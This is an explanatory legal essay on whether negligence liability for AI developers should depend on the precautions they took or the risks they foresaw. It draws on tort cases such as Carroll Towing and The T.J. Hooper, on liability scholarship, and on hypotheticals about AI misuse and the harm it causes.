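# Whether negligence liability for AI developers should depend on precautions taken or risks foreseen

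## What negligence law asks of an AI developer

Under negligence law, a person or firm is liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonably careful person or firm would take in the same situation. Negligence is part of tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation. In the United States it is mainly state law that judges have built up case by case, so it varies somewhat from state to state, and courts can apply it to new technologies without new legislation. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Most states have not settled whether AI models are also "products", which have their own liability rules.

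A negligence claim against a developer can turn on the precautions it took or on the risks it foresaw. A precaution is anything a developer does, or declines to do, that lowers the chance or severity of harm, including delaying or withholding a model. Lawyers use "foresight" to cover both foreseen risks, which the developer actually had in mind, and foreseeable risks, which a reasonable developer would have had in mind, whether or not this one did. The choice between precautions and foresight usually doesn't affect the result, because firms that look ahead also tend to take care. Following a single claim from start to finish makes it easier to see where it does.

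### One claim, five elements

A hypothetical from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, makes a convenient test case. A company releases a powerful general-purpose AI system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months a criminal uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. He could not have written it without the system, or with a version that had decent safeguards. Suppose further that the worm reaches a hospital and stops an infusion pump, and that a patient suffers a serious injury as a result. She has never used the system. She sues the developer. (Plaintiffs have already filed suits of roughly this shape; Ramakrishnan cites one over a chatbot user who killed his mother.)

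To win, the patient has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of her injury, and that the injury is of a kind that negligence law compensates. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds that American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause. They judge precautions when they decide breach.

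Duty is the obligation to take care toward the plaintiff, and a judge decides whether it exists. The patient has a fairly good case for a duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the general rule that a company owes a duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that defendants in most negligence cases do not contest duty. The criminal's involvement complicates the patient's case, because courts often decline to hold one person responsible for another's wrongdoing unless the defendant actively increased the danger. Distance from the defendant's act can also complicate it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some way off. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that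 the railroad owed her no duty because she stood outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to everyone and that the jury should weigh remoteness later, under proximate cause.

American law has never quite settled this. The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Its Third Restatement, adopted in 2010, is closer to Andrews's view because it takes foreseeability out of the duty question (Steenson, 2023). Before then, in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, Zipursky (2009) counted 47 states that gave foreseeability a significant role in duty. Abungu reports that most still do, with Arizona and Wisconsin among the exceptions. The dispute determines who rules on the developer's foresight. Where foreseeability is part of duty, a judge can end the patient's case before any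 jury hears what precautions the company took.

The jury does hear about precautions when it decides breach, which is whether the company did what a reasonably careful developer would have done before releasing the system to the public. The patient will point to evaluations the company didn't run and safeguards it didn't build. The company will reply that these would have cost too much or achieved too little, or that nobody could have foreseen the need for them. The last reply is about foresight, and it is a good defense if it is true.

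Factual cause depends on whether the patient would have escaped injury if the developer had taken the precaution it left out. Foresight plays no part in this test. The answer is given in the hypothetical, but in a real case this might be the hardest element to prove. A developer can argue that the extra safeguard would not have stopped this particular criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that a victim may never learn that anyone used an AI system against her.

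Proximate cause limits liability to harms of the kind that made the conduct risky. Zipursky retells the Restatement's example of a father who gives his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent and caused the injury. But it was negligent because of the danger of a shooting, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable. A test of foreseeability alone would make him liable, since anyone could foresee a child dropping a gun. The patient can meet this element more easily than the person with the injured foot, because malicious use is exactly the danger that misuse safeguards exist to reduce. The developer's best argument is that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. Under the modern approach, that argument works only if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have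 publicly warned about misuse. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for entirely foreseeable misuse, and a court could do the same for AI developers. Much also depends on how generally the patient may describe the harm, for example as a cyberattack, a worm or a stopped pump.

A developer might instead argue that the model's behavior was too unpredictable to foresee. Choi finds this much less persuasive, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself careless. He thinks the developer has a stronger case when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

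A patient with bodily harm can easily prove injury, but the requirement can defeat other claims. A developer that skips every test but hurts nobody is not liable in negligence, just like a driver who runs a red light and hits no one. A shop that lost only a day's sales to the worm would also struggle to recover damages, because courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss.

### The Hand formula

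The best-known account of how to weigh precautions comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men working with a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge and sank it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner negligent too, which would reduce what the owner could recover.

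Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if

B < P × L

Under Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that, with barges constantly shifting about in a busy wartime harbor, it was fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It recovered in full for the propeller damage, because the men handling the lines would have ignored the bargee had he been there to protest. His absence was therefore a factual cause of the sinking but not of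 the collision.

To apply the formula to the worm with invented numbers, suppose a misuse evaluation and the safeguards it would have prompted cost $2 million, and a worm would do $400 million of damage. Omitting these measures is negligent if they would have cut the chance of a worm by one percentage point, because that would prevent $4 million of expected harm. If they would have cut it by only a tenth of a percentage point, preventing $400,000 of harm, omitting them is not negligent.

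The measures and their price are the same in both versions. Only P, an estimate of risk, differs, so before a jury can decide whether the precautions were good enough, it needs to know whose estimate to use and as of what date. Hand's examples suggest using what people could see at the time. He says the danger is greater if a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded, and a person on the pier could see both. The Third Restatement explicitly makes foresight part of the precaution test. Its definition of negligence, reprinted in the H2O open casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, lists as primary factors the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity" and the burden of precautions. Zipursky reads this to mean that the jury should use the estimate a reasonable person would have made beforehand and ignore what everyone learned afterwards.

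Zipursky thinks the same is true of B. He imagines a builder who could have made a fireplace safer with a cheap, specially engineered resin. Surely it matters whether a reasonable architect could have known about the resin at the time. An AI developer is in the same position if researchers publish a cheap safeguard the month after it releases a model.

In practice juries have trouble ignoring hindsight, and AI may make this worse. Engineers can often work out why a bolt sheared, but even the developer may be unable to say why a neural network failed. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, worries that courts will then infer from the accident that someone must have omitted a precaution. B is also hard to measure, because a safeguard can burden outsiders. A model that refuses every question about software vulnerabilities hinders both criminals and the people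 trying to fix the vulnerabilities. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it can take account of a model's benefits to third parties. But Perry (2024) finds very few signs that courts have been willing to count the harm that precautions do to outsiders, so it would be optimistic to assume they will do so for AI.

Scholars also disagree about how well the formula describes negligence. According to Perry, the predominant view is that it exists to encourage efficient conduct. Zipursky accepts that B, P and L help someone who is trying to be careful, but denies that they define negligence, because jurors are supposed to decide what a reasonably prudent person would have done and, according to the standard textbook, most negligence is inadvertence rather than a calculated risk. This objection is fair for car accidents, but it seems weaker for the large AI companies, several of which assess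 a model's dangers before deliberately deciding whether to release it.

An AI developer can take several precautions. Before release, it can run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to find out how dangerous it is. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, give access to a small group of vetted users first, or delay release. The Justice Speakers Institute also lists clear warnings about a system's limits. After release, the developer can monitor use, cut off accounts and patch weaknesses. Htin argues that patching deserves a strict standard because a developer can often update a model over the internet, while a car manufacturer has to organize a recall, so the burden of precaution (B) is low and the excuse for inaction is weak. Refusal training, monitoring and access limits are safeguards that limit harm directly, whereas an evaluation prevents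 harm only if the company acts on the results. Because a developer can always withhold the model, it can never quite say that nothing would have prevented the harm, only that the available measures were too burdensome.

### Why honest belief is no defence

A developer's estimate of risk may differ from the estimate a reasonable developer would have made. The leading case on that gap is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a hayrick, a large stack of hay, near the edge of his land and close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. People argued about whether the hay, in its condition, would catch fire, and Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said that "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the stack as a precaution. The rick still caught fire, and the law report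 leaves open whether the chimney made things worse. The flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said Menlove should instead be held to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. American courts also apply this test, known as the objective standard.

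Menlove had foreseen the fire and had taken a precaution against it, but neither fact settled the case, because the jury had to decide whether a prudent man would have done more. His foresight still counted as evidence against him. Justice Park thought that after five weeks of warnings, the only reason to disturb the verdict would be to increase the damages.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, concludes that erratic behavior should not excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it, just as it does not excuse a person. Choi explains that the standard would require everyone who builds models, from the unpaid hobbyist to the expert, to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would not excuse them, and following an outdated industry custom would not be enough by itself to excuse them either. But they would not have to adopt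 cutting-edge research that has not yet been shown to work in practice.

A developer therefore gains little by not investigating risks. The law can attribute to a defendant knowledge it should have had, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Tindal remarked that it is "well known" that carelessly stacked hay can ferment and take fire, so Menlove would probably have lost even if nobody had warned him. According to Zipursky's summary of the Restatement's comments, negligence covers risks the defendant never considered, and reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely a harm is. The company in the worm case never ran a misuse evaluation. If a reasonable developer would have run one, a court can treat the company as knowing what the evaluation would have shown. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every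 major operating system and web browser. A developer that releases a comparable system after that announcement will struggle to argue that a worm was unforeseeable.

A harm is not reasonably foreseeable just because somebody could have imagined it. Zipursky takes "reasonably" to mean that jurors should ask whether it is fair to expect people to think that far ahead.

### Recklessness and strict liability

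Recklessness is consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. A developer is reckless if, for example, it has read an internal report showing that its model writes working computer worms and releases the model without safeguards anyway. It can be negligent without ever having thought about worms. A developer's actual state of mind matters most to the size of the award, because courts usually reserve punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) for reckless or malicious conduct.

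The line between negligence and recklessness is less clear than that suggests. The Second Restatement's definition of recklessness, quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, requires a substantially greater risk than negligence does, but it also covers a person who merely has "reason to know" the facts that reveal the risk. According to *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, courts have not interpreted the definition consistently.

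Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however much care it took. The patient would not need to prove breach, and the company's evaluations and safeguards would be no defence. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when done with reasonable care, and notes that the liability extends to foreseeable harms, so foreseeability still limits what the defendant is liable for. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably put frontier AI development in this category, though courts are reluctant to add to it.

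### Where precautions and foresight part

Suppose the patient has proved everything except breach. The table compares two rules for deciding breach, one based only on whether the developer's precautions were adequate and the other only on whether the developer actually foresaw the risk. The last column gives the likely result under current negligence law.

| Precautions | Risk | Liable if precautions decide? | Liable if actual foresight decides? | Present negligence law |
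| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate | Foreseen | Yes | Yes | Liable, with punitive damages possible |
| Adequate | Not foreseen | No | No | Not liable |
| Adequate | Foreseen | No | Yes | Not liable |
| Inadequate | Not foreseen | Yes | No | Liable if the risk was foreseeable |

The two rules give the same result when a company foresaw the worm but did too little to prevent it, and when a company took proper care but faced a risk it had not foreseen.

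The two tests give different results when a company knows that a skilled criminal will occasionally get past any filter, installs every safeguard worth its cost, and releases the model anyway. The remaining danger is called residual risk, the risk left after every available precaution short of not acting. If liability depended on foresight alone, the company would pay whenever that known risk came about, which is close to strict liability for any danger a developer recognizes. Under present law, the company is not liable if releasing the model was itself reasonable. That condition can be hard to meet, because withholding a model is also a precaution.

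The two rules also give different results for a company that took too little care because worms never occurred to it. A rule of actual foresight would excuse the company, especially if it had avoided looking for risks. Hardly anyone wants that result, and replacing "foreseen" with "foreseeable" mostly removes it. The company is then liable under either rule if a reasonable developer would have thought of worms. If no reasonable developer would have, a careful person using the Hand formula would have set P, the probability of harm, close to zero, and it is hard to see how the precautions were inadequate.

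The table simplifies by treating foresight as a yes-or-no matter. A company might foresee the worm but put the chance at one in ten thousand, when a careful developer with the same information would have said one in a hundred. The company's precautions could then be adequate for its own estimate but badly inadequate for the careful developer's. *Vaughan v. Menlove* implies that the precautions should be judged by the careful developer's estimate, however sincerely the company believed its own.

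## The case for judging developers by the precautions they took

If a developer's sincere belief about a risk is no defense, one might go slightly further and conclude that its beliefs should not matter to breach at all. A court would consider only what the developer did: which tests it ran, which safeguards it built, how it released the model and how it responded to early signs of trouble. What the developer actually foresaw could still affect punitive damages. Few scholars defend this view without qualification, but several have made good arguments for it.

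### What a court can see

The simplest argument is that precautions are easier to prove than beliefs. A court can check whether a developer ran a misuse evaluation, how long it took and what the developer changed afterwards. It is harder to establish what the developer believed, partly because people in the same company may have believed different things. An engineer may have thought the model was dangerous, her manager may have thought it was probably fine, and the chief executive may never have asked about the risk.

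Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that courts have long faced this problem with partnerships and corporations and can deal with it in two ways. They can ascribe an intention to the defendant, whatever its actual state of mind, or they can ignore intention and apply an objective standard, as they do in negligence cases.

Ayres and Balkin are mainly concerned with AI programs, which do not have intentions the way people do. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a rule that requires a guilty mind might leave nobody liable. They would therefore require the people who design and deploy these programs to take reasonable care. In defamation cases, that means choosing training material carefully, building filters, testing thoroughly and updating the system as new problems appear. A warning to users would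 not excuse a careless design.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that the usual reason for examining a defendant's state of mind does not apply to AI programs. Courts sometimes require proof of a guilty mind in order to protect speech, because people who fear a mistaken verdict may keep quiet. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. This argument seems weaker for developers, who can be frightened into withholding a useful model, but a negligence court can count the lost usefulness as part of the burden of a precaution. Ayres and Balkin don't claim that reasonable care is always enough. If the law would hold a human in the same role to strict liability or to the highest standard of care, they would hold the company using an AI program to the same rule.

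Developers can also easily manipulate the evidence of what they foresaw. A developer that expects to be sued can commission a memo concluding that misuse is unlikely and teach its staff to keep alarming words out of their emails. A thorough evaluation is harder to fake, because the easiest way to produce convincing records of one is usually to run it.

Finally, outsiders can compare what different developers did and learn from it. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham, recalls the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients and predict the disease's course. Some went from design to deployment within four weeks. Researchers later examined 62 tools that worked from chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. Reviews of the pandemic tools found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them. The reviewers did not need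 to know what any developer had been thinking, and later developers could learn from the findings what to fix.

Judging developers by their precautions has a weakness, because those precautions are often visible only to the developer. An injured person starts with little more than the model's behavior. Ramakrishnan expects that most people with good claims could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but thinks the cost might deter some from suing and push others into cheap settlements. For clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the behavior alone, though the developer could still try to show that it had been careful. He admits that this would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability.

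Lawsuits can also reveal hidden conduct. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has reason to investigate a company's procedures and internal arguments, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private suits over cars have helped start recalls. Lawsuits over AI may be having a similar effect. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in guardrails. Ramakrishnan found that developers have answered every such complaint about dangerous model behavior by defending their precautions. He found none that argued the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

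### How a court finds the standard

A court needs a standard against which to judge a developer's precautions. The Hand formula provides one in principle, but juries rarely have a reliable figure for the risk. They can more easily learn the usual practice in the trade, which lawyers call custom. A developer that omits a precaution all its competitors take will have trouble explaining why. A developer that followed custom has a stronger defense, but it can still be found negligent.

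The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but a gale caught them off the New Jersey coast and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' own sets were not working.

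The owner could point out that it had followed common practice. According to the excerpts in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, only one line supplied radios, and the others relied on their crews to provide them. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must have the last word. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful.

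Hand did not need to condemn the whole industry. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom, and he said a court could simply hold that the firms that thought a radio necessary were right. The opinion, available as Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, also describes four other tows that took shelter after receiving that morning's forecast or something like it. Hand treated their masters as impartial experts who had faced the same decision and shown by their conduct what they thought was prudent.

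This reasoning could matter a great deal for AI because developers' practices differ. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs that a user is in serious distress. If a user of another company's chatbot dies after showing such signs for weeks, the plaintiff can argue that failing to monitor conversations was like failing to carry a radio on a tug. The developer might reply that a radio works equally well on any tug, whereas a monitor built for one model may work badly on another. A court would have to decide whether that was true, but the developer could not win just by showing that many competitors had no monitor.

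Later courts have mostly followed Hand. According to Go Syfert, 250 opinions cite the case. In 1990 the Second Circuit said it could demand more of a defendant than the industry did if the industry lagged behind reasonable prudence. In 2013 the Seventh Circuit agreed that even formal industry standards do not settle a negligence claim. The First Circuit has been more cautious, saying that a court needs good reason to find that a whole trade has lagged.

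Voluntary standards can play the same part as custom. The best-known American example for AI is the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Organizations can use it to assess the risks of their own AI systems, but no general law requires them to. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that it could still have legal force, because American courts can look to such a framework when deciding what reasonable practice requires. A plaintiff could use it against a developer that had ignored it, and a developer that had followed it could offer that as evidence of care, though Choi cautions that complying with such standards would not be automatic proof.

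A jury that hears that a developer followed the framework still won't know whether its misuse filter was good enough. Choi observes that the framework lists broad principles such as safety, privacy and fairness, but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment." According to the framework itself, experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure these things. Aviation software is an example of what a more useful standard might look like. Kierans and colleagues describe rules that require developers to document their work throughout the software's life, so that regulators can audit it. Choi thinks more specific standards could develop for AI too, because the commercial systems use similar methods and the community that builds them is fairly small.

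### Letting the profession decide

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find an industry's customs unreasonable, but courts usually defer more to doctors and lawyers. In a malpractice case, the jury decides whether the defendant departed from the profession's accepted practices, and generally may not decide that those practices were themselves unreasonable. A doctor can meet this standard, called customary care, by following a respectable minority school of thought.

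In a separate article, *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) explains that this deference makes sense only when uncertain science makes the work depend on personal judgment, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and the service is vital to society. Under those conditions, a jury that sees a dead patient may blame the doctor too readily, which might make an essential service hard to sustain. Choi stresses that customary care is not necessarily a lower standard than reasonable care, because a profession might expect more of its members than a jury would.

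He doubts that AI development fully qualifies. It produces bad outcomes, but he thinks it leaves less room for judgment than ordinary software development does. Developers tend to choose from a narrow range of settings that have worked before, and much of the result depends on the training data. Experts may therefore come to agree on what good practice is, in which case juries could apply ordinary reasonable care. He also thought in 2024 that AI was not yet an essential service, and so favored strict liability for the near term. His view that AI was not yet essential has probably held up least well, since by 2026 Ramakrishnan was describing AI models at work as programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives. In his own essay on negligence, Choi is more favorable to customary care because he thinks AI practices are changing too fast for courts to settle on a single standard.

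Sharma would go much further and turn AI engineering into a licensed profession, with mandatory technical and ethical standards and tribunals to discipline members who ignore them. The customary care standard would then protect careful engineers from juries that distrust them. It would also give them a reason to refuse when an employer told them to cut corners, as a surgeon can refuse to rush an operation. Sharma thinks courts will not apply this standard to AI engineers unless licensing is mandatory. Choi disagrees, because courts first applied it to doctors when medical education and ethics were still unsettled.

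A licensed profession could also make clear who is responsible for a mistake. When two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, the engineer argued that someone else on the project was responsible. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this, holding that whoever puts their seal on a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives an AI product final approval responsible for everything from the training data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

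The danger is that a profession will set its standards too low. A review on Jotwell, a site that covers new legal scholarship, suggests that customary care would help people pushing for better AI development. It could equally help people who want to keep current practices. The tugs' owner would probably have won under customary care, since most of the industry did not supply radios. Choi acknowledges the worry that professionals will protect each other through a "conspiracy of silence." He replies that experts would at least have to explain the industry's customs in open court, and that some practices are so bad that a jury could condemn them without expert help.

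Medicine's record is mixed. Sharma reports that state legislatures wrote practice guidelines into law, and that the guidelines then went out of date while patients could not challenge them. Medical boards, Sharma adds, lack the staff to monitor doctors properly. Sharma's proposed remedies include putting members of the public on the licensing board and giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Courts have occasionally set the standard of care themselves. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for following their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under forty for glaucoma.

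For now, the case for fully deferring to AI developers' customs looks weak. The customs are new, and the companies that set them are racing each other to release products. It makes sense to let juries consider these customs without being bound by them.

### When the firm cannot pay for the harm

Ramakrishnan offers another argument for judging precautions, which applies when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs twice its assets or ten times as much. Under negligence, it can escape liability by taking reasonable care, which gives it a reason to take precautions even against disasters that would bankrupt it.

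He gives the example of a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways to release a model. Either way there is a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage after the safer release and $5 trillion after the riskier one, which is also more profitable. Under strict liability the firm would choose the riskier release, because either disaster would wipe it out. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help the firm persuade a jury that it had been careful. If the firm had $900 billion, improving its chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points would be worth $900 million to it (10% of 1% of $900 billion). That could easily change its decision, unless the riskier release would bring in more than $900 million in extra profit.

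A second example gives a less favorable result. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut the risk to 1% with a basic safety regime for $10 million, to 0.5% with an advanced one for $50 million, or to 0.1% with a comprehensive one for $200 million. The table shows the cost of each choice in millions of dollars. The last column adds the price of the regime to the firm's expected loss under strict liability, which is the probability of disaster multiplied by the $5 billion it has to lose.

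| Safety regime | Price | Risk of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Firm's own expected cost under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 200 + 5 = 205 |

The Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, because every step up to it prevents far more harm than it costs:

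- The basic regime costs $10 million and prevents $2 billion of expected harm.
- Moving from basic to advanced costs another $40 million and prevents another $1 billion.
- Moving from advanced to comprehensive costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million.

Under strict liability, the firm would stop at the basic regime, which costs it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one. The firm ignores most of the benefit of going further because other people would bear most of the loss.

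Now suppose that courts apply negligence, and that a firm meeting the legal standard faces no liability. If the standard is the advanced regime, the firm will comply, because compliance costs $50 million, while taking only basic precautions and risking a lawsuit would cost $60 million. But if the standard is the comprehensive regime, compliance costs $200 million, so the firm would do better to choose the basic regime and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

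On Ramakrishnan's own numbers, negligence gives this firm a significant incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, though he writes that it does so for both. Once the firm has taken basic precautions, complete protection from liability is worth just $50 million to it, and the comprehensive regime would cost an extra $190 million. If a court applied the Hand formula correctly, this firm would therefore take no more care than it would under strict liability. It would take more if the court demanded less than the formula requires.

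The argument still fails if the firm is unsure what a jury will accept. Suppose the firm expects to lose any case in which it took only basic precautions. It would then choose the advanced regime only if it thought a jury was more than 60% likely to find that regime adequate. It would not choose the comprehensive regime even if it were certain that a jury would find it adequate.

Negligence does slightly better than strict liability with richer firms. If the other numbers stay the same, a firm would comply with a comprehensive negligence standard once it had more than $30 billion to lose, whereas under strict liability it would adopt the same regime only once it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Google is well above both figures, and most start-ups are far below them.

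So negligence can give better incentives than strict liability when a firm cannot pay, but only if the firm can afford to meet the standard and has enough to lose. Its advantage is clearest in cases like the trillion-dollar example, where the precaution would make a disaster smaller rather than less likely. Ramakrishnan also argues that, under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection against ruin. The lawyer cannot say that under strict liability, so decisions may fall to people who worry less about risk. This seems plausible, though he offers no direct evidence.

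### The problem of box-ticking

If courts reward precautions, developers may concentrate on the ones that look good in court. Kierans and colleagues draw this warning from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, citing research finding that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. This allowed serious safety problems to persist while companies complied with formal procedures. An AI developer could do something similar by running well-known tests that it expects its model to pass. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defense relies partly on a scorecard showing that the model passed its safety tests. A jury would still have to decide whether those tests could have detected the danger the family describes.

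Part of the answer is that reasonable care was never meant to be a checklist. A plaintiff can point to any cheap and effective precaution that the developer left out, even if no standard lists it and no one else in the industry takes it. This also answers much of the worry that the rule would protect an industry with poor habits, an objection that is stronger against customary care than against ordinary negligence. In practice, though, someone has to explain to the jury that the industry's precautions are poor. Ramakrishnan notes that much of the best technical expertise is inside the leading AI companies, so plaintiffs may struggle to find independent experts who know enough.

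Kierans and colleagues would improve the standards themselves by having developers record, under the NIST framework, how they engaged with safety problems, which trade-offs they made and why. Such records would make box-ticking harder and help juries distinguish serious safety work from work done for show. But they would also make foresight relevant again, because a jury cannot judge a developer's reasons for omitting a safeguard without asking which dangers the developer considered and which it should have considered. For example, a filter that blocks requests for computer worms may be an excellent precaution against a cyberattack on a hospital but would not protect a teenager whose chatbot is encouraging him to kill himself.

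## The case for judging developers by the risks they foresaw or should have foreseen

Foresight is hard to avoid once a court asks which dangers a developer's precautions were supposed to guard against. A rule based on foresight could take two forms. A rule of actual foresight would make a developer liable only for risks it knowingly imposed on people, while a rule of constructive foresight would also make it liable for carelessness toward risks it should have thought of. Courts use constructive foresight in negligence cases, but some philosophers think only actual foresight can justify blame.

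### Whether ignorance is an excuse

People who hurt someone often say they didn't know it would happen, and we usually accept this if their ignorance wasn't their fault. Deciding when it was their fault is difficult. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known the risk if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. During the treatment he did his best given what he believed, so if he did anything blameworthy, it seems to have been his earlier failure to read the journal. Smith calls this a "benighting" act because it left him ignorant of the risk, and she asks whether he is to blame only for that act or also for the injury.

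Michael Zimmerman takes the idea further in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong without realizing it is to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. They are to blame for their ignorance only if they are to blame for something they did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading a journal.
3. If they didn't realize that the earlier conduct was wrong, the first two steps apply to that conduct as well.
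4. So blame always depends on a moment when the person did something they believed was wrong.

On this view, the doctor is to blame only if at some point he thought he ought to read the journal and didn't, so he is blameless if he sincerely believed it could wait. Zimmerman accepts that the view excuses many people we ordinarily blame.

It would also excuse many AI developers. Abungu imagines a hospital that relies on an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little or no supervision) to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Suppose nobody at the developer had considered this danger. On Zimmerman's view, someone there is to blame only if they knowingly did wrong earlier, for example by approving the release while believing the company owed hospitals a proper test first. If everyone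 thought the test was unnecessary, nobody is to blame.

The usual reply is that carelessness is itself a fault, whether or not the careless person notices it. H. L. A. Hart defended this view in "Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility" (1961). He imagined a workman who throws building materials off a roof into a busy street without looking. If the workman says he just didn't think, he is describing what he did wrong. Hart would blame him as long as he was able to look and had a fair chance to do so. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), discusses a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car, gets caught up in a problem at her children's school and forgets the dog. She never chose to endanger it, but most people would blame her anyway. Sher thinks this blame can be justified because her lapse comes from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is.

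Zimmerman could answer that most people are wrong about the dog, since nobody can decide to remember something that has slipped their mind. Examples probably won't settle this, because people have different intuitions about them. But the disagreement matters less for companies than for individuals. A person's attention can lapse for no reason, whereas a company usually decides how many people will look for dangers and how long they will have. Whoever makes those decisions often has some idea of what the company is giving up, so even Zimmerman might find someone to blame.

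Negligence liability also doesn't require blame in Zimmerman's sense. Menlove had to pay for his neighbor's cottages even if he had honestly used his best judgment about the hayrick. Someone has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer for that to be the person whose conduct fell short than the neighbor. Zimmerman's argument has more force when a court is deciding whether to punish, and punitive damages usually already require recklessness or malice.

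### What a reasonable developer would have foreseen

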